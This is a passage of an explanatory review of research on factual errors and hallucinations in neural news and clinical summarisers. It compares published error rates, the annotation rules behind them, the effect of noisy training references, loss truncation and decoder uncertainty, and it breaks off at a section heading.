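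That conclusion is a little too strong for these numbers. Moving from 76.1% to 79.6% copied words corresponds to a gain of only about 0.6 points along the same line, while loss truncation gained 3.8. The ordinary model was less faithful than expected for the amount it copied, and loss truncation made up most of that deficit. The control does show that training on a quarter of the data, chosen only for its copying, could have done as well. With 200 headlines per system, gaps of a point or two from the line could also be due to chance.

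The selector does better than the control. It takes the four headlines that the separately trained models generate for an article, scores each with an automatic faithfulness checker, and picks the passing headline with the most new wording. Its headlines were slightly more faithful than the ordinary model's (84.2% against 83.3%), although far fewer of their words came from the article.

Shen and colleagues instead let the pointer edit the word it points to, for example by turning "jordan" into "jordanian" or "girl" into "child". In the human evaluation, this version scored 0.74 for faithfulness, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary pointer. Its Gigaword headlines also contained more new wording. The edits can go wrong, as when "death row prisoner" became "deaths row", but each edited word is still based on a particular word in the article.

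Ladhak and colleagues also worked out how well a perfect selector would do, by using the human judgements to choose among the four headlines. Faithfulness rose to 98%, with only 63.6% of the words coming from the article. So for almost every article, at least one of the four models had written a faithful headline, often with a good deal of new wording, and the hard part was identifying it.

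## How often did summarisers of 2016 to 2022 get facts wrong?

Published estimates of the share of summaries with factual errors range from 8% to 97% for the pointer-generator alone. The lowest figure comes from CNN/Daily Mail and the highest from XSum, but even on CNN/Daily Mail one team's figure is three times another's. The systems are all out of date now, and the checkers counted factual errors of every kind, not just those involving rare words.

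### Where the "30%" comes from

The count that later papers quote most is an early one by Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017). In *Faithful to the Original*, they had a recurrent model with attention but no pointer write a headline for each of 100 random sentences from the Gigaword test set. They checked the headlines by hand and judged 68 faithful, 27 "fake" and 5 unclear. Unclear headlines were too incomplete to judge, for instance because they consisted only of UNK.

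They also tested their own model, which reads short statements of who did what alongside the sentence. Other software extracts these statements beforehand. This model wrote 87 faithful headlines, 6 fake ones and 7 unclear ones.

The paper's "nearly 30%" is rounded up from 27. With only 100 headlines, the first model's true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 37%. Cao and colleagues do not say how many people judged each headline or how often the judges agreed.

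Their main example is a sentence about officials postponing the return of Bosnian Muslim refugees after the UN refugee agency withdrew from a joint scheme. In the headline, the refugees themselves are "postponed" and the agency has pulled out of Bosnia. Every word in the headline, or one close to it, appears in the article, but the verbs have the wrong subject or object. The headline still has a ROUGE-1 of 0.57.

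Judges also cannot see most wrong figures and many wrong names in Gigaword summaries, because the dataset masks digits and words that occur fewer than five times. A rare verb such as "thwart" could still cause a visible error if it occurred at least five times.

Later papers dropped most of these details. Pagnoni and colleagues cite the study to say that about 30% of summaries have factual inconsistencies, and *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) attributes the figure to "abstractive models" in general. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) write "up to 30%" and cite four studies.

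In the earlier paper, one of the four, Kryściński and colleagues reviewed 200 articles paired with summaries from various abstractive models and found consistency problems in 60 pairs (30%). The agreement with the Gigaword figure is probably a coincidence, because the systems were different and the texts were longer. In their printed example, the summary wrongly describes a teacher who tackled a gunman at a school as the person who "opened fire".

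### Errors in summaries of whole articles

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers check 100 CNN/Daily Mail summaries from each of three systems. Nine workers compared each summary with its article and labelled every sentence correct, incorrect or unclear. A program merged their labels, giving more weight to workers who seemed reliable. A summary counted as incorrect if any of its sentences was incorrect.

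Factual errors appeared in 8% of summaries from the pointer-generator with coverage, 26% from a system that selects sentences and then rewrites them, and 25% from a system that selects words before passing them to a pointer-generator. Chawla and colleagues, using different judges, also found errors in 8 of 100 pointer-generator summaries.

Falke and colleagues attribute the difference to the other two systems copying less. Length doesn't explain it, because the system that selects words wrote the shortest summaries (54 words on average, against 60 for the pointer-generator). ROUGE would have ranked the systems wrongly, since the pointer-generator had the lowest scores of the three.

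The same paper's figure of 42.1% comes from an experiment on choosing between alternative summaries. The researchers sampled five summaries for each of 200 articles and kept only the 107 articles with at least one correct and one incorrect summary, so the figure is not a general error rate.

### Errors in one-sentence BBC summaries

Error rates on XSum were far higher. Maynez and colleagues trained three annotators to mark every unsupported span in summaries of 500 BBC articles and label it as intrinsic or extrinsic. The researchers counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked the same word. The annotators then checked the hallucinated summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google to see whether they were true anyway.

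The study covered four systems and the human-written reference summaries. Two of the systems are transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. Transformers rely on attention throughout instead of reading words in order. The figures are percentages of all summaries.

| Source of summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
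| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| Human reference | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not judged |

The systems' totals were about as good as those of the journalists who wrote the references, but the systems misrepresented the article more than twice as often, and most of what they added was false.

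The two transformers have almost the same design, but one started from BERT's pretrained weights. Pretraining reduced the share of hallucinated summaries by about six points and raised the share that were faithful or at least true by about nine, from 25.3% to 34.7%. The two models did not differ significantly in either intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations, so there is stronger evidence that pretraining made summaries truer than that it made them more faithful.

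Later work often misquotes these results. The 2022 survey gives 64.1% as the share of the pretrained model's summaries that contain hallucinations, but that figure covers only extrinsic ones, and 73.1% contain hallucinations of either kind. Maynez and colleagues write that over 90% of this model's hallucinations are erroneous, but their own table gives 89%.

Errors look less common when researchers count individual names, dates and numbers. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) extracted 2,838 of these from 800 XSum summaries by BART, another pretrained model. The source articles supported 67.7%. Another 15.5% were true additions, such as the first name of a politician whom the article calls only "Mr Juncker". False additions made up 14.8%, and 1.9% appeared in the article but were misused in the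 summary.

So about half of the unsupported items were true, compared with about a tenth of the hallucinated summaries from the earlier pretrained model. BART may have learned more facts, but the unit of counting also affects the comparison. A summary with one true addition and one false one counts as false, whereas counting the items separately gives one true and one false.

### Which part of the statement was wrong?

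Pagnoni and colleagues applied their seven error types to both datasets, using 250 articles from each. Three crowd workers who had passed a test on the error types judged every sentence, and the researchers planted false sentences to check that the workers were paying attention. A summary counted as wrong if most of the workers found an error in at least one sentence.

The first column of figures gives the percentage of summaries that were wrong. The other columns give the percentage of those wrong summaries that had each of the six main types of error. These percentages can add up to more than 100 because one summary can contain several types.

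| Data | System | Wrong | Participant | Predicate | Circumstance | Outside content | Pronoun | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Recurrent, no pointer | 74.8 | 46 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 24 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Pointer-generator | 26.5 | 46 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 21 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Word selection | 62.6 | 56 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 21 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BertSum | 27.2 | 37 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 23 | 10 |
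| CNN/Daily Mail | BART | 23.8 | 25 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 33 | 17 |
| XSum | Pointer-generator | 96.9 | 28 | 16 | 11 | 34 | 1 | 13 |
| XSum | Convolutional network | 89.8 | 24 | 10 | 18 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| XSum | Transformer, not pretrained | 96.9 | 32 | 10 | 15 | 44 | 0 | 1 |
| XSum | Transformer, pretrained | 83.7 | 25 | 10 | 23 | 38 | 0 | 3 |

The first two rows come closest to measuring how the pointer affected accuracy. The recurrent model without a pointer, which resembles See and colleagues' baseline, made factual errors in nearly three times as many summaries as the pointer-generator. The gap is far too large to be chance, though the two models may differ in other ways.

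On CNN/Daily Mail, wrong participants were the most common error for every system except BART, whose most common error was a pronoun with no clear referent. Multiplying the columns shows that about 34% of the recurrent model's summaries had a wrong participant, compared with 12% for the pointer-generator and 6% for BART. On XSum, the most common error for every system was content from outside the article.

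The paper's main text gives the totals the other way round, as 23% for BertSum and 27% for BART. The averages are the same either way, and the difference between the two totals is small enough that it could be due to chance.

*HALoGEN* (2025) applied similar categories to newer language models and found that grammatical errors had become rare, but wrong entities and predicates were still common.

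### Why do the counts disagree?

| Study | Items judged | Judges | Rule for an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 100 Gigaword headlines per system | The researchers | Headline is "fake" | 27% for the baseline |
| Falke and colleagues | 100 CNN/Daily Mail summaries per system | Nine crowd workers | At least one incorrect sentence | 8–26% |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | 250 CNN/Daily Mail summaries per system | Three crowd workers | Majority finds an error in a sentence | 24–75% |
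| Pagnoni and colleagues | 250 XSum summaries per system | Three crowd workers | Majority finds an error in the sentence | 84–97% |
| Maynez and colleagues | 500 XSum summaries per system | Three trained annotators | All three mark the same word | 73–79% |
| Cao, Dong and Cheung | 2,838 names, dates and numbers in XSum summaries | Two researchers and three students | Article does not support the item | 32% |

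The error rate depended most on the dataset. Pagnoni and colleagues found factual errors in 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries they checked and 92% of the XSum ones. XSum's reference summaries use new words and include background that the article leaves out, and models trained on them learn to do the same.

The error rate also depends on whether one counts sentences or summaries. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues split CNN/Daily Mail summaries from ten systems into sentences and labelled each one. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) reports an error rate of 14% for the 931 sentences in the development part of this collection. If errors fell independently at that rate, about 36% of three-sentence summaries would contain at least one (1 − 0.86³).

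Length affects the comparison between headlines and summaries in the same way. Cao and colleagues' baseline generated about eight words per headline, or one fake headline for every 30 words of output. The pointer-generator in Falke and colleagues' study generated one incorrect summary for every 750 words.

Counting hallucinated words instead of summaries that contain hallucinations can reverse the ranking of two models. On XSum, the pointer-generator had fewer summaries with extrinsic hallucinations than the pretrained transformer (63.3% against 64.1%). But its hallucinated passages were longer, and the annotators marked 12,075 words of extrinsic content in its summaries, compared with 9,302 in the transformer's.

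The effect of strictness can be isolated quite well, because Pagnoni and colleagues took their XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues. They report rates 11 to 22 points higher for the same four systems. One reason is probably the voting rule. Suppose every summary contains an error and each annotator independently notices it 90% of the time. All three would notice it in 73% of the summaries, but at least two would notice it in 97%. The real annotators' judgements were surely not independent, so the rule's effect would have been smaller, but it could still account for much of the gap.

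Researchers who reuse the data can change the rule again. *TRUE* (2022), which converts several collections into yes-or-no labels, takes a majority vote for the XSum summaries instead of requiring all three annotators to agree. For another collection, it counts a summary as consistent only if every expert gave it the top score.

The two CNN/Daily Mail studies also defined errors differently. Falke and colleagues judged whether each sentence was correct given the article. Pagnoni and colleagues also counted pronouns without a clear referent and sentences too ungrammatical to understand. Without these two types, at most 14% of the pointer-generator's summaries would count as wrong instead of 26.5%, which is consistent with the 8 in a sample of 100 that Falke and colleagues found.

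The same correction doesn't reconcile the two studies' figures for the system that selects words. One study found wrong participants in about 35% of the system's summaries, while the other found errors of any kind in 25%. A difference that large is only just plausible by chance, so the judges probably differed in how carefully they read.

### How far did the judges agree?

Checking a summary against an article is hard. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Falke and colleagues compared crowd workers' merged labels with those of two people from their own laboratory, and kappa levelled off at 0.74 with nine workers. In a separate test, people who saw a correct and an incorrect summary sentence about the same content chose the wrong one 16% of the time.

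Kryściński, McCann and colleagues found crowd workers' labels too unreliable, so they labelled the sentences themselves. Pagnoni and colleagues had more success with crowd workers by training and testing them. On 201 sentences, the workers' majority label agreed with an expert's with a kappa of 0.86, although agreement among individual workers was only 0.58.

Workers agreed less on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.39 even for sentences that all three considered wrong. Pronoun errors were particularly hard to agree on. When two workers reported one and the third disagreed, the third usually saw no error. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that someone who has just read the article fills in the missing name without noticing.

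*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine collections of human judgements and found 100 summaries that two collections had labelled differently. For 98 of them, the two collections were those of Pagnoni and colleagues and Maynez and colleagues. When Tang, Goyal and colleagues converted both sets of labels to the same error types, the shares of each type looked very different, even though the summaries were the same.

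The overall rates are therefore more reliable than the breakdown by type, and a difference between two systems within one study means more than a difference between studies. Pretrained models probably did better than earlier ones on XSum, since both studies of the same outputs found this, but one study measured an improvement of 6 points and the other 13.

### How many of the errors involved rare words?

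Nobody seems to have published a count of summarisation errors sorted by how common the words were. The 30% figure is not such a count. Cao and colleagues say the typical fake headline pairs a verb with the wrong subject or object, and that their baseline tends to pick the words closest to the verb.

Falke and colleagues list wrong subjects and objects, confused numbers, misattributed quotes and hypothetical events reported as real, none of which depends on a rare word. In one example, the Duchess of Cambridge is about to have her second child, but the pointer-generator produced "prince george is due to give birth". In another, the article only discusses what would happen if a judge approved new police training materials, but the summary presents the approval as fact.

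Rare-word substitution is harder to rule out in one of their examples. An article says that Jim Jepps used a blog to defend "rape fantasies", and the summary wrongly attributes this to Natalie Bennett, then leader of the Green Party. "Jepps" is probably the rarer name in British news, so the model may have replaced it with a more common one. But the pointer-generator can copy names, and it could have produced the same sentence by incorrectly joining two parts of the article.

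Kryściński, McCann and colleagues report that most errors involve wrong names, numbers or pronouns, and that wrong negations are less common. They give no figures, and a wrong name can be just as rare as the right one. Goyal and Durrett sorted errors by grammatical role and found that those in CNN/Daily Mail summaries were mostly false statements about events, which arose when a model shortened a sentence or merged two. In one summary, two boys from Delaware are in critical condition in the US Virgin Islands, when they were actually in hospital after a trip there.

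Pagnoni and colleagues' table allows a rough upper limit on the rate of substitutions like "destabilize", which would normally count as wrong predicates. The recurrent model without a pointer had a wrong predicate in about 8% of its summaries (11% of 74.8%), and some of those errors must have involved only common words. Workers often confused wrong predicates with outside content, so adding that category gives a more cautious limit of about 19%. For BART, the corresponding figures are 1% and 5%.

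No similar limit can be set for names and nouns. The recurrent model got participants wrong in 34% of its summaries, but these errors include both rare names replaced by common ones and common names swapped with each other. Separating the two would require identifying the correct word for each error and looking up how often both words occurred in the training summaries. It would also require checking how often the model reproduced equally rare words correctly, because a high share of errors on rare words might only mean that news articles contain many rare names.

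Cao, Dong and Cheung used a language model to calculate how probable each name, date or number was given the rest of the summary, both with and without the article. Most false additions had low probabilities in both cases. If summarisers mainly replaced unusual names with predictable ones, as the simplest version of the rare-word explanation holds, the probabilities without the article should have been fairly high. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a false name can be improbable and still be more probable than the correct one, and the study did not compare the two.

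The nearest recent test of frequency is *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), in which language models had to match clinical terms to codes in a standard list and sometimes invented a code. The researchers estimated how common each medical concept was from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of invented codes was −0.04, where −1 would mean that rarer concepts always had higher rates. However, the frequencies came from hospital notes rather than the models' training text, and recalling a code is a different task from reproducing a word that is already in the input.

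## Do training summaries teach the model to fabricate?

Maynez and colleagues found that XSum's reference summaries add content from outside the article even more often than the systems trained on them do. The systems may therefore have learned to fabricate from their training summaries. If a reference contains a name that the article lacks, a model can lower its loss on that name only by guessing it.

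### A first name the article lacks

*Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) includes an XSum article in which a rugby player called Lam explains why he is staying at Bristol. The reference summary begins "Bristol flanker Jack Lam" and reports that he has signed "a new two-year contract with the Championship club until 2018". The article gives his surname and club, but not his first name, his position, Bristol's division or the year the contract ends. It mentions "two more years" only in a remark about his age.

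The journalist did not make these details up. News stories usually give a person's full name once, at the top, and then use only the surname. XSum removes the opening sentence from the article and uses it as the summary, so "Jack" was missing from the model's input.

In training, the loss at the word after "flanker" is −log P("Jack"). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious model follows the article and gives "Lam" a probability of 0.99 and "Jack" 0.0001. A guessing model has learned that reference summaries often have a first name here. It gives "Lam" 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 over first names, including 0.014 for "Jack".

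| Next word in the reference | Cautious model's loss | Guessing model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Jack" | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| "Lam" | 0.01 | 1.2 |

If more than about a fifth of reference summaries add a first name at this point, the model that guesses one has the lower average loss. Training therefore favours guessing, even though neither model can identify the player's first name.

The guessing model does not always include a guess in its summary. "Lam" is still its most probable word, because the 0.7 probability is split among many first names. Fabrication is more likely when a detail has only a few plausible values, or when the preceding words require that detail, as when a date has to follow "until".

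The words a model has already written can also narrow its choice of the next one. One system that Maynez and colleagues tested called the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". Nigel Farage had long led UKIP, a rival party, so "Nigel" was probably by far the most likely first name once the model had written "UKIP leader".

These guesses also favour common words, because the probabilities follow the training frequencies when the article gives no evidence about a name, as they did for "Norway" and "Tunisia". The result can look like a rare-word substitution if the correct name was rarer, but the model has not replaced any word in the article.

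### How much of the reference text is unsupported?

Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 77% of XSum's references, and it was often a large part of the summary. On average, each annotator marked 1.2 passages per reference as coming from outside the article, and the marked passages averaged seven words. That is between eight and nine words of a summary that averages 23.

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used software to find the names in reference summaries and check whether each one appeared in the article. In the training data, the articles contained 96.5% of the names for CNN/Daily Mail, 90.6% for Newsroom (a collection of 1.3 million news summaries) and 79.0% for XSum.

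This measure counts a name as supported if any significant part of it occurs in the article, so "Jack Lam" passes because the article contains "Lam". It also leaves out dates and numbers, including the "2018" in the same summary. The true share of unsupported details must therefore be higher.

Gigaword headlines have the same problem. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 of them and judged that 35% required facts missing from the input sentence. In one, Microsoft releases a software upgrade on "Thursday", but the input sentence does not mention a day.

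Automatic checkers give less consistent results. *mFACE* (2022) applied one to XLSum, a dataset of BBC stories in 45 languages. The share of training summaries that the checker judged to be supported ranged from 28% for Punjabi to 69% for Japanese, and was below half in all but three languages. Some of this variation may be because the checker is less accurate in some languages.

*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) used automatic scores to filter several datasets and kept 58% of the training pairs in XSum and 54% in CNN/Daily Mail. The name counts suggest that CNN/Daily Mail is much cleaner, so these percentages probably depend heavily on the scoring method and the cut-off.

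### Training without the unsupported names

References and models both add outside content, but this does not prove that the references cause the models to do so. A better test is to change the references and retrain the model. Nan and colleagues deleted every reference sentence that contained an unsupported name, and dropped the training pair if no sentence was left. They then trained BART separately on the original and filtered data.

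| Dataset | Training pairs dropped | Model's names found in article: original data | Model's names found in article: filtered data | ROUGE-1: original data | ROUGE-1: filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 7% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.1% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 43.7 | 43.4 |
| XSum | 34% | 93.6% | 98.2% | 45.6 | 45.4 |

On XSum, the share of names that the article did not support fell from 6.4% to 1.8%, while ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.2. This is strong evidence that reference summaries with unsupported names cause a model to fabricate names.

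In one example, an article describes a study of coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands. The model trained on the original data compared them with people in the UK, which the article does not mention. The model trained on filtered data wrote that the desire to drink coffee "may be encoded in our DNA".

That summary avoids the error by naming no country. Such omissions cannot be the main reason the filtered model makes fewer mistakes, because its recall of the names in the reference summaries fell only from 80.3% to 79.6%.

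The filtered model may also copy more, since its training summaries stay closer to the articles. Ladhak and colleagues showed that training on such summaries is enough to make a model more faithful, but Nan and colleagues do not report how much their models copied.

The test articles were also the easier ones, because Nan and colleagues left out those whose reference summaries contained unsupported names. The excluded articles often lack a name that belongs in the summary, so a model may be more likely to invent one.

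Cao, Dong and Cheung sorted XSum into about 50,000 clean pairs and 150,000 potentially noisy ones, then varied the proportion of noisy pairs in a training set of fixed size. As that proportion rose, a smaller share of the names, dates and numbers in the model's summaries was true, but ROUGE scores went up.

The higher ROUGE score does not mean the summaries were better. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) reports that systems scoring higher on ROUGE-L against XSum's references tend to get lower faithfulness ratings from people. The correlation became much more positive when freelance writers supplied new references. Noisy references therefore cause problems in both training and evaluation, because models learn from them to add unsupported details and then score higher for doing so.

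Training on clean references did not remove all the errors. Cao, Dong and Cheung trained BART and PEGASUS, another pretrained summariser, on the same 50,000 clean pairs. Their automatic classifier labelled 91.8% of BART's names, dates and numbers as true, but only 84.8% of PEGASUS's. The training summaries were identical, so the seven-point difference must come from the models.

Noisy references also do not explain which name a model adds. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a PEGASUS summary that mentions "Ivan Watson", a CNN correspondent who does not appear in the article. Other training articles mention him in connection with Yemen, and the model probably learned the association from them.

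### Ignoring the hardest examples

Kang and Hashimoto argue that the usual training loss makes this problem worse. The loss is infinite if the model gives even one reference summary a probability of zero, so the model must keep some probability on every kind of reference, including those that nobody could have predicted from the article.

In the Gigaword sample, headlines that needed new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. By these figures, the headlines that needed new facts made up 35% of the sample but produced 47% of the total loss. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 needed new facts. High loss is therefore a rough sign of unsupported content, although a headline can also be hard to predict because it is long or unusually worded.

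Their method, loss truncation, uses this sign to decide which examples to ignore:

1. Train the model in the usual way for a while, because its losses at the start reveal little about the examples.
2. Keep a record of the losses on the last 10,000 examples, and use it to set a cut-off above which a chosen fraction of them lies.
3. Continue training, but skip any example whose loss is above the cut-off.

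On Gigaword, the method ignores 60% of the training headlines. If only 35% of the headlines need facts that are not in the article, the ignored headlines include at least 25% of the dataset that the article fully supports. This is at least 38% of all the supported headlines.

To get the most faithful headlines, Kang and Hashimoto also generated a set of candidates for each article and chose one at random from the tenth with the highest probability under the model. Crowd workers then rated the headlines for faithfulness, meaning how much of each headline's information the article contained. This method averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines the model learned from and 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search.

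The rating does not show how much of the improvement came from loss truncation, because the ordinary model used a different method to select headlines. In a separate, fairer comparison, both models drew words at random according to their probabilities. Truncation raised a human-based quality score from 0.58 to 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered diversity from 0.98 to 0.88. Choosing only the most probable headlines lowered diversity much further, to 0.12.

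### When does a model learn to fabricate?

Goyal and colleagues examined BART and PEGASUS at ten stages of training on XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and a collection of media interviews. At each stage, the model summarised 800 articles and an automatic checker looked for factual errors.

The models copied heavily at first. On XSum, BART reached the references' level of rewording after only 10% of training. From then on, its rewording stayed about the same and its ROUGE-1 rose from 41.9 to 44.7, but its rate of factual errors gradually increased. More rewording therefore cannot explain the increase in errors. Goyal and colleagues think the model was learning the unsupported details in the references.

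An example from XSum supports this. The reference summary describes a suspect package at a political party's offices. The word "package" appears in the article, and the model learned early in training to predict it with confidence. The model learned "Party", which Goyal and colleagues class as unsupported, later and with less confidence.

They used this difference to apply loss truncation to individual words. They trained normally on XSum for 5,000 steps, then ignored the half of the words with the highest loss for another 5,000 steps. In the summary about Lam, they ignored "Jack", "Championship", "until" and "2018" during the second stage, but kept "Lam". They also ignored "two" but kept "year", which is easy to predict after "two".

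The resulting model made fewer factual errors than one with ordinary training, and its ROUGE scores and amount of rewording were similar. Ignoring whole summaries during training, as Kang and Hashimoto did, brought no improvement on XSum. Goyal and colleagues suggest this is because three or four unsupported words in a 20-word summary change its average loss too little for the method to single it out.

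XSum may also contain too few clean summaries for that method. If 77% of the references have unsupported content, then even if the half that the method ignores are all bad, 27 of every 50 that remain are bad too. The method is more likely to work on Gigaword, where about 65% of the headlines are clean.

### Newer models and hospital notes

Doctors' summaries for patients give a more direct test, because researchers have corrected the reference summaries by hand. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) took 100 summaries written by doctors at a Boston hospital. Two medical students compared them with the notes a model would receive and marked 286 errors or unsupported details. Most of the marked details were probably true, since a doctor may know things the notes leave out.

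The researchers then removed or replaced these details and trained the language model Llama 2 on the same notes, paired with either the original or the corrected summaries. Errors fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, while missing key facts hardly changed (3.77 and 3.73). Medical jargon rose from 1.05 to 1.68 terms per summary. The test covered only 20 patients and the number of errors varied widely between summaries, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

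GPT-4, which was given five example summaries in its prompt instead of being trained on them, averaged 0.70 errors per summary with the original examples and 0.40 with corrected ones. It averaged 0.45 with no examples. The original examples may have made it slightly worse, but these differences amount to only a few errors in total.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer and smaller model, Llama 3.1, on the same kind of notes. Training on clinician-written summaries raised the number of errors from 29 to 57. The fluency rating rose from 4.05 to 4.53 out of 5, but the rating for consistency with the notes fell from 4.08 to 3.03.

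The researchers also used a program to mark suspected errors in the model's own summaries, which the model then revised. Training the model to prefer the revised versions to the originals reduced the number of errors to 15.

Both studies separate details that the notes do not support from statements that contradict them:

| Model | Training summaries | Unsupported details | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
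| Llama 2 | Doctors' originals | 49 | 3 |
| Llama 2 | Corrected by hand | 27 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 | No further training | 21 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 | Clinicians' originals | 50 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 | Preference for revised summaries | 7 | 8 |

The training summaries had a large effect on unsupported details but almost none on contradictions. The pattern is the same in both studies, though the counts of contradictions are small. Contradictions fell to 5 with one error detector and 1 with another when Llama 3.1 revised its summaries after the detector had marked suspected errors. Checking the finished text against the source seems to help with mistakes that better training summaries don't fix.

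Some recent work no longer uses the original references for training. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites evidence that even openly available language models write better summaries than the references in well-known datasets. Its training data consists of summaries by four such models, in which GPT-4o marked the passages that the source does not support.

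### Can noisy references explain "destabilize"?

Training on noisy references rewards a model for adding details that the article lacks. The Nigerian article already contained "thwart", so the model did not have to supply that detail itself. A reference that used "thwart" would have trained the model to reproduce the word, and one that used "stop" would have trained it to paraphrase, but neither would have trained it to write the opposite.

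The systems in Maynez and colleagues' study also could not have learned most of their other misrepresentations of the article by imitating the references. Such errors were more than twice as common in the systems' summaries as in the references, and some of those in the references were harmless, such as calling Barack Obama "President" when the article does not quite state this.

See and colleagues also trained their baseline on CNN/Daily Mail, the cleanest of the three datasets by Nan and colleagues' count. The pointer-generator was trained on the same dataset and made far fewer factual errors than a model like the baseline, so noise in the reference summaries cannot explain the difference.

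Noisy references could still contribute indirectly. If a model often sees references that depart from the article, it may learn to rely less on the article, even where the article has the right word. It would then need stronger evidence to choose "thwart" over a more common word. This effect should be small on CNN/Daily Mail, where nearly all the names in the references also appear in the articles.

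Ignoring words with a high loss might make rare-word substitution more common. A rare word often has a high loss even when the article supports it, because the model has had few training steps on it. Goyal and colleagues' method can't distinguish such a word from an unsupported one. At one stage it ignored "Bristol" in the summary about Lam, although the article names the club. If it also ignored "thwart", the model would miss some of the few training steps that raise that word's probability.

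## When does the decoder follow its expectations and ignore the source?

When Wilber and colleagues forced See and colleagues' summariser to generate every word, its summary of the article about Raheem Sterling ended with "click here for all the latest premier league news". The article has no such line, but the human-written summary ends with a similar one about Liverpool, so the model had probably seen many like it in training. A version trained on XSum summarised an article about a rollercoaster crash and wrote that "firefighters are continuing to search for a man", although the article describes the rescue in the past tense. Wilber and colleagues suspect that this is a stock phrase of news reports, but they did not count how often it occurs.

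A summariser is also a language model. It has learned which words usually follow which, and could continue a summary with no article at all. Write $x$ for the article and $y$ for the summary so far. The log-probability of the next word $w$ then has two parts:

$$\log P(w \mid y, x) = \log P(w \mid y) + \log \frac{P(w \mid y, x)}{P(w \mid y)}$$

The first part measures how strongly the decoder would expect the word without the article. The second, called pointwise mutual information, is positive if the article makes the word more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. After "New", the word "York" scores well on expectation alone. After "able to", hundreds of verbs are possible, so "thwart" scores well only if the article makes it more likely.

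A decoder that follows its expectations favours words that often come after the preceding words, and these can be rare overall. This differs from the output-layer account, in which the decoder favours words that are common overall. Showing that a model followed its expectations therefore doesn't by itself show that word frequency affected its choice.

### Measuring the decoder's uncertainty

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at a step:

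$$H = -\sum_w P(w)\log P(w)$$

Entropy is zero if one word has all the probability, 0.69 if two words share it equally, and 9.2 if 10,000 words do. An entropy of $H$ corresponds to a choice among $e^H$ equally likely words.

If the article strongly supports one word, the decoder assigns that word most of the probability and entropy is low. Entropy is high when neither the article nor the preceding words strongly favour one candidate. The leading words are then likely to have similar probabilities, so a small advantage from the decoder's expectations can determine which one it chooses.

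Entropy is an imperfect predictor of errors. It is also high when several words would be correct, such as "thwart", "stop" and "prevent", and it is low when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong word.

Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, measured the entropy of BART's and PEGASUS's next-word predictions as the models wrote summaries. They excluded the least likely words, which together had about 5% of the probability, and grouped the predictions by whether the latest pair of words also occurred in the article. The table gives the median entropies.

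| Dataset | Word pair found in the article | New word pair |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.95 | 2.27 |
| XSum | 1.20 | 1.75 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, the model's entropy for a typical word pair copied from the source was equivalent to a choice between two or three equally likely words, compared with nearly ten for a new pair. Entropy was highest at the start of a sentence. On CNN/Daily Mail it then dropped quickly, probably because the model had found a sentence to copy, while on XSum it stayed fairly high until near the end.

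Short factual details were among the model's most certain choices. In "16 felony counts", no word had an entropy above 0.07. At low-entropy steps, attention focused on the previous summary word and the word about to be written, which suggests that the model was locating its position in the article and copying the next word. Xu and colleagues did not check whether the summaries were accurate.

In See and colleagues' pointer-generator, the generation probability tended to fall as the entropy of the output layer rose. Wilber and colleagues report correlations of −0.47 on CNN/Daily Mail and −0.55 on XSum. The model therefore tends to rely more on copying from the source when the output layer is least certain, which may be one reason it makes fewer errors than the baseline.

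### Does uncertainty mark the start of a fabrication?

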